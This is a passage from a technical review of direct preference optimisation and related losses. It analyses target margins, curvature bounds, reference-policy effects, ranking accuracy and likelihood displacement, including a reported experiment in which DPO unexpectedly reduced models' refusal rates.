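Some of the paper's classifications also conflict with its own conditions. It classifies IPO as reducible, although IPO's squared loss falls until the margin reaches the target and then rises, which breaks the third condition. The paper assigns DPO and IPO different forms, even though they have the same score and differ only in the final function. Yet it assigns the same form to DPO and its label-smoothed version, which also differ in the final function. As the paper defines them, SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and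 ORPO compares whole responses, so the two can rank responses differently. A 10-token response averaging −1 per token totals −10, and a 30-token response averaging −0.5 totals −15, so SimPO scores the second higher and ORPO scores the first higher.

The conditions are more informative when applied to target margins. Gaikwad's version of SimPO omits $\gamma$. A constant target fails the first condition when treated as an added term, because the margins around a cycle of three responses sum to $-3\gamma$. It passes only as part of the final function. ODPO's offset with $f(u) = u$ passes as an added term. The same distinction determined the best margin when annotators disagree. ξ-DPO fails the second condition because its denominator differs from pair to pair, even though $d$ always has the same sign as SimPO's margin without the target.

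### Curvature and coverage

Knowing where a loss has its minimum does not reveal how good a policy is when training ends slightly above it. Agarwal and colleagues bound the distance between a trained policy $\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$ for a given loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

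The excess loss $\varepsilon$ is the loss minus its minimum. The curvature $c$ measures how sharply the loss bends around its minimum, and $R$ bounds the size of the log-ratio difference. The coverage constant $C$ is small if the data contain the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce. If $\pi^*$ gives half its probability to a response that makes up 1% of the data, a simple sufficient bound on $C$ is at least 50.

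A flat loss is a problem because a large error in the margin barely increases the loss. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the logistic loss is proportional to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.0007 at 7.3. The bound is therefore better for the squared loss, and more so as margins grow.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the logistic loss, since each loss has its own $\pi^*$. The theorem assumes that some policy in the class is optimal for every pair. For the squared loss, this requires preference probabilities to be linear in the reward difference. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, linearity would imply that 130% prefer A to C, whereas Bradley-Terry gives 98.8%. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the linear model is less realistic.

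They tested the prediction by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using a logistic loss and a squared loss. They ran each loss with the reference policy in the margin (DPO and IPO, respectively) and without it. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the starting model. All four versions improved at a similar rate at first. Both logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed near their peak.

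| Loss | Reference policy in the margin | Log-ratio difference at the end | Reported curvature |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic | Yes (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | No | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | Yes (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | No | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At the $\beta$ of 0.1 used for the logistic loss, a log-ratio difference of 73.2 is a DPO margin of 7.3. The reported curvatures omit a factor of $\beta^2$ that the theorem requires. Including it widens the gap between DPO and IPO from about 3,000-fold to about 75,000-fold, because IPO's squared loss used $\beta = 0.5$. The measurements agree with the direction of the theory, but not with the numerical value of the bound. With $R = 73$, the factor $e^R/2$ exceeds $10^{31}$, so the bound places no practical limit on how bad the policy can be.

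Tang and colleagues found much less difference between losses. They also used summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, and trained with six losses, many values of $\beta$ and up to 20,000 steps. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and peak quality was about the same for all six. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. When PaLM 2 judged the summaries instead, the best $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 1 for all losses, and again none was clearly better.

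Tang and colleagues explain the different values of $\beta$ by expanding the loss around a margin of zero. The linear term raises the average margin, and the quadratic term keeps the policy near the reference policy. The ratio of the quadratic term to the linear term is half as large in the logistic loss as in the squared loss, which predicts a twofold difference in the best $\beta$ rather than a tenfold one. The expansion predicts no difference between the exponential and squared losses. Most of the gap must therefore come from behaviour at large margins, where the squared loss pushes the margin back down and the other losses do not.

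The two experiments are compatible. Tang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints across many values of $\beta$, whereas Agarwal and colleagues tried three values, none above 1, and followed each run past its peak. A logistic loss can apparently match the quality of a squared loss if training stops at the right time. The stopping time matters less with the squared loss, because its target limits the margin even when training continues.

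## Margins measured against the reference policy

DPO has no target margin in its formula, but the reference policy acts as one. Let $g_\theta$ be the log-probability gap of a pair under the trained policy and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the gap under the reference policy. The DPO margin is then

$$m = \beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A positive margin therefore means only that the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference policy did, which is a relative preference. An absolute preference requires $g_\theta > 0$, meaning that the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. A positive margin guarantees an absolute preference if the reference policy already favours the preferred response, but not if it favours the dispreferred one.

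### An optimal policy with the wrong ranking

At the population optimum, the margin equals the true reward difference $\Delta r$, so the optimal gap is

$$g^* = g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference gap is −3, so the dispreferred response is 20 times as probable as the preferred one. The true reward difference is 0.2, so 55% of annotators choose the preferred response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal gap is $-3 + 0.2/0.1 = -1$. The margin is then positive, at 0.2, but the dispreferred response is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one under the optimal policy.

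The table compares three policies, assuming these are the only two responses. RLHF maximises the mean reward minus the KL penalty, with the dispreferred response's reward set to zero.

| Policy | Gap | DPO margin | Average DPO loss | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | −3 | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.009 |
| Optimal policy | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6882 | 0.026 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6894 | 0.014 |

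The policy with the wrong ranking scores better under both DPO and RLHF than the one that treats the responses equally. The preference is too weak at this $\beta$ to justify a larger departure from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal gap would be +1. In general, the optimal policy favours the preferred response only if $g_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$.

### The hinge loss at large beta

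For any number $u$, $\log(1+e^{-u})$ lies between $\max(0,-u)$ and $\max(0,-u) + \ln 2$. Setting $u = \beta(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\max(0,\,g_{\mathrm{ref}}-g_\theta) \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\beta} \;\le\; \max(0,\,g_{\mathrm{ref}}-g_\theta) + \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the two bounds converge, so the loss divided by $\beta$ tends to a hinge loss whose target for the policy's gap is the reference policy's gap. If the reference gap is −3, a policy with a gap of −2.9 has met the target.

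This limit is a poor guide to ordinary training. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bounds are 6.9 apart, and the scaled DPO loss starts training at the upper bound. If annotators disagree, however large the majority, the hinge loss is lowest at exactly $g_\theta = g_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so minimising it would leave the reference policy's gap unchanged.

In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho uses the hinge form to ask which pairs contribute to learning. He gives the reference gap its own coefficient, here called $\lambda$, so the loss is $\max(0, \lambda g_{\mathrm{ref}} - \beta g_\theta)$. He does this because two reference policies can rank every pair identically but differ in how sharply they separate the responses, and a separate coefficient can correct for this difference.

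With $\lambda = \beta$, a run that starts from the reference policy has a hinge loss of zero on every pair and learns nothing. The original DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, where every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, so Cho is wrong to infer that it would also start close to zero, with very little learning.

His broader point, that the reference term can direct learning towards some pairs and away from others, is correct when $\lambda$ differs from $\beta$. The initial weight in the logistic loss is then $\sigma((\lambda-\beta)\,g_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The table gives this weight for $\beta = 0.1$.

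| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Reference gap of −20 (wrong ranking) | Reference gap of +20 (correct ranking) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (no reference policy) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Standard DPO initially treats pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly the same as pairs it ranks incorrectly. A larger $\lambda$ concentrates learning on the correctly ranked pairs, as Cho describes, and a smaller $\lambda$ concentrates it on the incorrectly ranked ones.

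Changing $\lambda$ also changes the optimal gap, which is $(\lambda g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r)/\beta$. This is the RLHF optimum for a different reference policy, obtained by raising the original policy's probabilities to the power $\lambda/\beta$ and rescaling them. In the example with a reference gap of −3, any $\lambda$ below 0.067 makes the optimal gap positive.

Deng, Feng and Lei (*AMaPO*, 2025) also treat the reference gap as a target that can have the wrong sign. They argue that DPO spends too much gradient on correctly ranked pairs and too little on misranked ones. The DPO weight depends only on how far the gap has moved from its starting point, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a pair that has moved from −20 to −10 has the same weight, 0.27, as one that has moved from 20 to 30. If the aim is a correct ranking, only the first pair needs further training. They therefore replace SimPO's constant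 target with one that is large for misranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones.

### Is the equivalence with RLHF conditional?

Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) draw the stronger conclusion that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $g_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ on every pair, which means that the optimal policy favours every preferred response. When this condition fails, they argue, RLHF converges to $g^*$ while DPO optimises relative advantage over the reference policy. They call the policies with $g_{\mathrm{ref}} < g_\theta < 0$ the "undesirable solution space" because they have a lower DPO loss than the reference policy but still rank the pair wrongly.

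The worked example violates the paper's condition, yet DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, −1. The main text calls the condition essential for substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model. An appendix clarifies that this substitution is algebraic and holds for either sign of $g^*$, and that only the equivalence of the objectives needs the condition.

The appendix's argument for this narrower claim is that the DPO loss always falls as the gap rises, so DPO's optimum is infinite while RLHF's is finite. This is true when all the labels for a pair agree, but then it is true for every reference gap, including those that satisfy the condition. When annotators disagree in the proportions that Bradley-Terry predicts, DPO has the finite optimum $g^*$. Neither result depends on the sign of $g^*$.

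The proof that the condition is necessary has the same flaw. It starts from the optimal policy, raises the gap of one pair by $2\varepsilon$, and calculates the change in the DPO loss as

$$p_0 \log\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta r + 2\beta\varepsilon)} < 0,$$

where $p_0$ is the pair's share of the data. The reference gap does not appear in this expression. The same calculation would therefore show that $\pi^*$ is suboptimal for DPO even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

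The calculation is wrong because it counts only the labels that favour the preferred response. Raising the gap from −1 to 0 in the example lowers the loss on those labels from 0.598 to 0.554 but raises it on the other 45% from 0.798 to 0.854, so the average loss increases. In a later proof, Yang and colleagues themselves give DPO's optimal gap as $g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, with no condition on its sign. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already derived this formula for both DPO and RLHF in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

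In a further appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also produce a policy that favours the dispreferred response. They consider this a legitimate trade-off in RLHF, because developers can diagnose it and adjust $\beta$, but say that in DPO the loss curve does not reveal the problem. They are right about the loss curve, but developers can adjust $\beta$ in DPO too, and they can monitor the policy's gap directly, since training already computes both log-probabilities.

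### Slow progress on misranked pairs

Yang and colleagues also say that the gradient is small when the reference gap is very negative. This is false at the start of training, when the gradient's weight is 0.5 for any reference gap. But the weight shrinks as the policy's gap rises, and can be very small by the time that gap reaches zero.

The table shows this point for a pair with unanimous labels and $\beta = 0.1$. The last column uses the constant-gradient model from earlier sections, in which the number of steps needed to reach a margin $m$ is proportional to $m + e^m - 1$.

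| Reference gap | Margin when the gap reaches zero | Loss at that point | Gradient weight | Steps needed, relative to first row |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 4 |
| −20 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 13 |
| −47 | 4.7 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 175 |

Training slows but does not stop, because the weight on a unanimous pair never reaches zero. A short run can still end with the pair misranked, even though the loss has fallen well below its starting value. This is a practical concern even if DPO and RLHF have the same optima.

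Large negative gaps are common. Yang and colleagues measured the reference gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by a reward model and found a standard deviation of 46.7. Part of this spread comes from length. At a log-probability of −1 per token, 50 extra tokens in the preferred response lower the gap by 50.

They also report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition at $\beta = 0.1$. This figure depends on the reward differences, which average only 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, a difference of 0.02 would mean annotators choose the better response 50.5% of the time. These seem more likely to be raw reward-model scores on a different scale. With differences this small, the violation rate nearly equals the share of pairs the reference policy misranks.

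If 75% of annotators agreed on each pair, the reward difference would be 1.10. Assuming the reference gaps are roughly normally distributed, the violation rate would then be about 37% at $\beta = 0.1$ and below 1% at $\beta = 0.01$.

### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO) to obtain an absolute preference. They add $\gamma$ times the average log-probability gap on the training pairs to the RLHF objective. Despite the method's name, this term is a bonus rather than a constraint. It leaves the objective without a maximum because it grows without bound as the probability of a dispreferred response approaches zero, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite.

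The CPO loss comes from a condition for a stationary point of this objective, with the reference policy's probabilities in place of the unknown optimal ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m - T)\big], \qquad T = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

CPO is therefore DPO with a target margin for each pair. The target is largest when the reference policy gives the responses low probabilities.

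With whole-response probabilities, the target would be enormous. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of $e^{-200}$, whose reciprocal is about $10^{87}$. Every gradient weight would be 1, and training would just raise the average margin. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.25$, so they presumably used per-token probabilities or the constant target that an appendix suggests as a simplification.

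Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\gamma$ gives every pair a positive optimal gap. They assume that $T$ adds its full value to the optimal margin. But $T$ is the same whichever response the annotator chooses, so when annotators disagree it adds less than its full value, as a constant target does. In the example with a reference gap of −3, their formula implies that $T = 0.1$ would raise the optimal gap from −1 to 0. The actual optimum is −0.9, and reaching 0 requires $T \approx 0.70$. The guarantee therefore needs a higher threshold than the one they give.

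The table shows the main results of fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and nine other methods. The resulting models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 13.5 | 14.2 | 19.2 (17.8–20.7) |
| IPO | 20.4 | 21.5 | 26.9 (25.3–28.5) |
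| DPO | 25.1 | 24.6 | 28.9 (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 23.5 | 30.0 (27.3–32.3) |
| CPO | 26.6 | 25.2 | 32.6 (30.7–35.0) |

CPO clearly beats DPO on Arena-Hard, but its interval overlaps with SimPO's, and the differences on AlpacaEval 2 are small. The baselines also look weak. Fan and colleagues measured much higher length-controlled win rates for DPO on two Llama3-8B set-ups, although their starting model also scored higher.

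The gains were larger when the reference policy was deliberately bad. Yang and colleagues took 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses in that portion, and used the result as the reference policy for training on the rest. The length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. A newer judge scored these runs, so their win rates are not comparable with those in the main results.

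CPO evidently works better from a poor starting point, but the experiment does not show why. Like any positive target in a logistic loss, $T$ increases the gradient weights and so speeds up training. A comparison with DPO at a higher learning rate would have helped separate this effect from the correction of misranked pairs.

One of their own baselines suggests that negative targets are not the main problem. It uses the DPO loss but replaces every negative reference gap with zero, so no pair has a negative target. Its length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

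This baseline is closely related to E-CPOC, a stricter variant that Yang and colleagues analyse but do not test. E-CPOC requires every gap to be at least $\gamma$. Without the smoothing that they add, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - \max(g_{\mathrm{ref}}, \gamma))\big).$$

At $\gamma = 0$, this is the clipped baseline. For pairs with a reference gap below $\gamma$, the loss does not depend on the reference policy and has a constant target.

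### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured what they call ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. It differs from reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin. If the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses rises from −20 under the reference policy to −10 after training, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy.

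Most of the preference-trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. These models are from an earlier generation, dating from 2023 and early 2024. The table gives the figures for AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human labels per pair. The idealised accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive $g^*$, where $g^*$ is calculated from the proportions of annotators who preferred each response. This accuracy depends on $\beta$, and the table shows the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

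| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised | Ranking accuracy per token | Idealised per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Dividing log-probabilities by length raises the accuracy from below 50% to slightly above it. This is consistent with a length effect, because preferred responses are usually longer.

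The idealised accuracies are probably too high. When all the annotators of a pair agree, the formula treats the true preference as certain and makes $g^*$ infinite, however badly the reference policy ranks the pair. But a few annotators will often all agree even when the true preference is moderate. Chen, Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that a single label is not evidence that the preference is certain.

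The idealised accuracy measures the same condition as the violation rate of Yang and colleagues. A median accuracy of 99% implies violations on 1% of pairs, but they found violations on 45.5%. The models and datasets differ, and so do the reward estimates, which are probably too large in the 2024 calculation and too small in the 2026 one. Neither figure reliably estimates how often the optimal policy ranks a pair wrongly.

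Low ranking accuracy after training comes mostly from the reference model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that reference models also rank poorly, that fine-tuning them on preferred responses barely helps, and that DPO rarely reverses a ranking. This is consistent with the step counts above. They also prove that if the reference policy ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the trained policy ranks it correctly too. Any loss below $\ln 2$ would be enough, because the margin is then positive.

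The 2026 measurements suggest that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a somewhat newer model, has no better ranking accuracy before further preference training. Its violation rate of 45.5% implies a ranking accuracy of about 54%, since the reward differences are so small. Deng and colleagues report that their adaptive target improves ranking accuracy.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference policy. But a policy is unlikely to generate either of two specific long responses, so which one it ranks higher has little direct effect on what users see. The authors do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate while the policy was close to the reference policy, but the two moved in opposite directions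 once the policy was far from it.

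## Rising margins with falling response probabilities

The DPO margin depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so it rises whenever both fall and the dispreferred one falls further. A policy can therefore rank every pair correctly and still give the preferred responses less probability than it did before training.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred response to 0.01 and the other to 0.0001. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is

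$$0.1\left[\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.0001}{0.10}\right] = 0.1 \ln 100 = 0.46,$$

and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.489. Yet the preferred response is ten times less likely than before, and the share of all other responses has grown from 80% to 99%. A policy that gave the two responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 would have exactly the same margin and loss.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses during training, even as the loss falls. It calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The degenerate policies at infinite margin are an extreme case, but displacement also occurs at ordinary margins. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both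 chosen and rejected responses also drop sharply on test prompts.

### Overlapping gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition for the preferred response to fall. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. To first order,

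$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The log-probability gap changes by $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The preferred response nevertheless falls if $g_w\cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$.

| Dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
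| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Rises | Rises |

Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement". The dot product of the two gradients cannot exceed both of their squared lengths, so the preferred response's probability can fall only if its gradient is the shorter one, which they report is often the case.

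Words that the two responses share can become less likely in both even as the margin grows. Suppose the same word follows the point where the responses differ, and the policy gives it a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the other. Assume for simplicity that there are only two possible words and that any change to the logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) applies equally in both contexts. The gradients of the word's log-probability with respect to the logits are then (0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.4). Their dot product is 0.08, and their squared lengths are 0.02 and 0.32. A DPO step therefore changes the word's log-probability by $-0.06C$ in the preferred response and $-0.24C$ in the other, where $C > 0$ scales with the step size. The margin grows because the log-probability falls more in the dispreferred response.

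The word that distinguishes the two responses behaves as intended. If both alternatives start out equally likely, the preferred one gains $C$, so it takes 17 shared words like the one above to outweigh that gain. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the shared words are more predictable in the preferred response. Words before the difference have no effect because their gradients cancel.

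An experiment tested the prediction by training GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct label's log-probability rose. It fell when both labels were followed by "sentiment", and fell further when they were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". The longer the shared ending, the more similar the two gradients were, as predicted.

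Mistral 7B and Llama3 8B were trained on Reddit summaries with several losses. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO, which uses a length-normalised score, and IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, lowered the per-token averages of both responses, so neither feature prevents the preferred response's probability from falling. Losses that explicitly reward the preferred response's likelihood raised its log-probability.

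### The role of hidden representations

Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. A language model converts the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, then gives each possible next token $z$ the logit $W_z\cdot h$, where $W_z$ is a vector belonging to that token. Their analysis treats all these vectors as freely trainable. For one pair, the preferred token's probability falls if

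$$(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,W_w\cdot W_l + \sum_{z\ne w,l}\pi_z\,W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l) \;>\; (1-\pi_w)\|W_w\|^2 + \pi_l\|W_l\|^2 + (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\|h\|^2.$$

The left side is large when the two tokens have similar vectors, or when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction $W_w - W_l$. Those other tokens then gain probability.

Suppose the only tokens are "Never", "No" and "Yes", with one-dimensional vectors of −2, −1 and 1, and $h$ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely. The left side of the condition is 2.33 and the right side is 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises $h$, because $W_w - W_l = 1$. At $h = 0.3$, with the token vectors held fixed, the probability of "Never" has fallen from 33% to 21%, but the probability of "No" has also fallen, to 28%, while that of "Yes" has risen to 51%.

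Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, using a dataset of statements that a model accepts or rejects with one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Initial probability of preferred token | Lowest probability during DPO | Examples of tokens that gained |
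|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The fall in the third row is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

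This does not contradict the theorem by Yuan and colleagues that a single preferred token always gains probability, because the theorem assumes that the hidden vectors $h$ stay fixed. Under that assumption, the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to $(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\|h\|^2$, which is never negative.

For longer responses, the condition also involves the hidden vectors at every token. Razin and colleagues simplify these terms into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

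$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along each response. This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. It is a predictor rather than an exact condition, because the simplification sets all the coefficients in the full formula to one.

The CHES score was tested by running DPO on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. On UltraFeedback, the higher the score, the more the preferred responses' log-probability fell, for all the models tested. In low-scoring pairs, the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. However, the CHES score may partly reflect length, since dispreferred responses were often longer than preferred ones in the high-scoring pairs.

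Other pairs in the dataset can also lower a preferred token's probability. This happens when the token is dispreferred for a related prompt, and sometimes even when it does not appear in the other pair.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on the downward push on the dispreferred response. In a softmax, a small step that lowers $\log\pi_l$ changes the log-probability of every other response $i$ in proportion to

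$$\pi_i + \pi_l - \sum_j \pi_j^2.$$

The probability of response $i$ therefore falls if $\pi_i < \sum_j\pi_j^2 - \pi_l$. The most probable alternative always gains probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and note that it is strongest when the distribution is concentrated on a few responses and the dispreferred response is already unlikely.

Suppose the most likely response has a probability of 0.80, the preferred one 0.10, another 0.09 and the dispreferred one 0.01. The threshold is 0.65, so the downward push raises only the most likely response's probability. It changes the preferred response's log-probability by −0.55 times the step size.

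DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which in this example adds 1.46 times the step size. This more than compensates, leaving a net change of +0.91, which matches the fixed-$h$ formula above if $\|h\| = 1$. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred probability cannot fall in this setting, so squeezing alone does not explain displacement. In a real model, the two responses have different contexts and the hidden vectors move, so the upward push may not compensate. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with both pushes.

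Researchers tracked response probabilities during DPO in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. The log-probabilities of preferred responses, dispreferred responses and paraphrases of both all fell. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers took the most likely next token at each position in the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The models' next-token predictions had become much more concentrated, although the selected tokens don't necessarily form a response the model would generate.

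These experiments used models that are now old, but later papers report the effect in other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in models that process images as well as text, and attributes it to dispreferred responses that are too easy to reject. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in logistic regression and proposes reducing how strongly training lowers a dispreferred response's probability once that probability is very low. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow in directions where the loss is sharply curved, and changes the optimiser instead.

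Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that a result about single updates cannot explain a whole training run. They measured whether the upward and downward parts of each DPO update made the final model's own responses more likely. For prompts similar to the training data, the upward part accounted for most of the increase, and the downward part had no clear effect on it. For prompts from a different dataset, the downward part at first made the final responses less likely and only later made them more likely. They found this reversal in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Their results contradict the idea that squeezing steers training throughout, but they did not directly measure what causes preferred responses to lose probability.

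### Training towards refusals can reduce them

Ren and Sutherland's account suggests using responses sampled from the model itself, because these are less likely to have very low probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise links the late fall in the probability of preferred responses to downward pushes on unlikely ones. But Razin and colleagues found severe displacement even with the model's own responses.

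Researchers tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from the model and ranked refusals above compliant answers. If both responses were refusals or both were compliant, a reward model ranked them. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

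On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The declines on test prompts were similar. Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers also reduced refusal rates. Ranking the responses within these pairs at random made little difference, so reward model errors are unlikely to have caused the declines.

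### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to reward the preferred response's probability as well as the margin:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The extra term changes the condition for the preferred response to fall to

$$g_w\cdot g_l > \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}\right)\|g_w\|^2.$$

In the shared-word example, the dot product is four times $\|g_w\|^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ must be at least 0.15 to prevent the fall at a margin of zero, but only 0.036 at a margin of 2. The likelihood term becomes more influential as the margin grows because the DPO gradient shrinks.

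This loss approaches its lower limit only if the margin goes to infinity and the preferred response's probability goes to one, which rules out policies like the one in the opening example. Minimising the loss is therefore no longer equivalent to maximising the margin, even for one pair with unanimous labels.

If annotators disagree, the likelihood term also changes the finite optimal margin. Suppose 75% prefer the first response, the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. The margin that minimises the DPO loss is 1.10. Adding the likelihood term with $\lambda = 1$ lowers this to 0.12 for a fully flexible policy, and gives every response outside the pair zero probability. The RLHF objective would not produce this policy. Its KL penalty falls infinitely steeply as a response's probability rises from zero, so giving the responses outside the pair a little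 probability always improves the objective.

In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It penalises the preferred response only when its probability falls below the reference policy's. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(m - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right).$$

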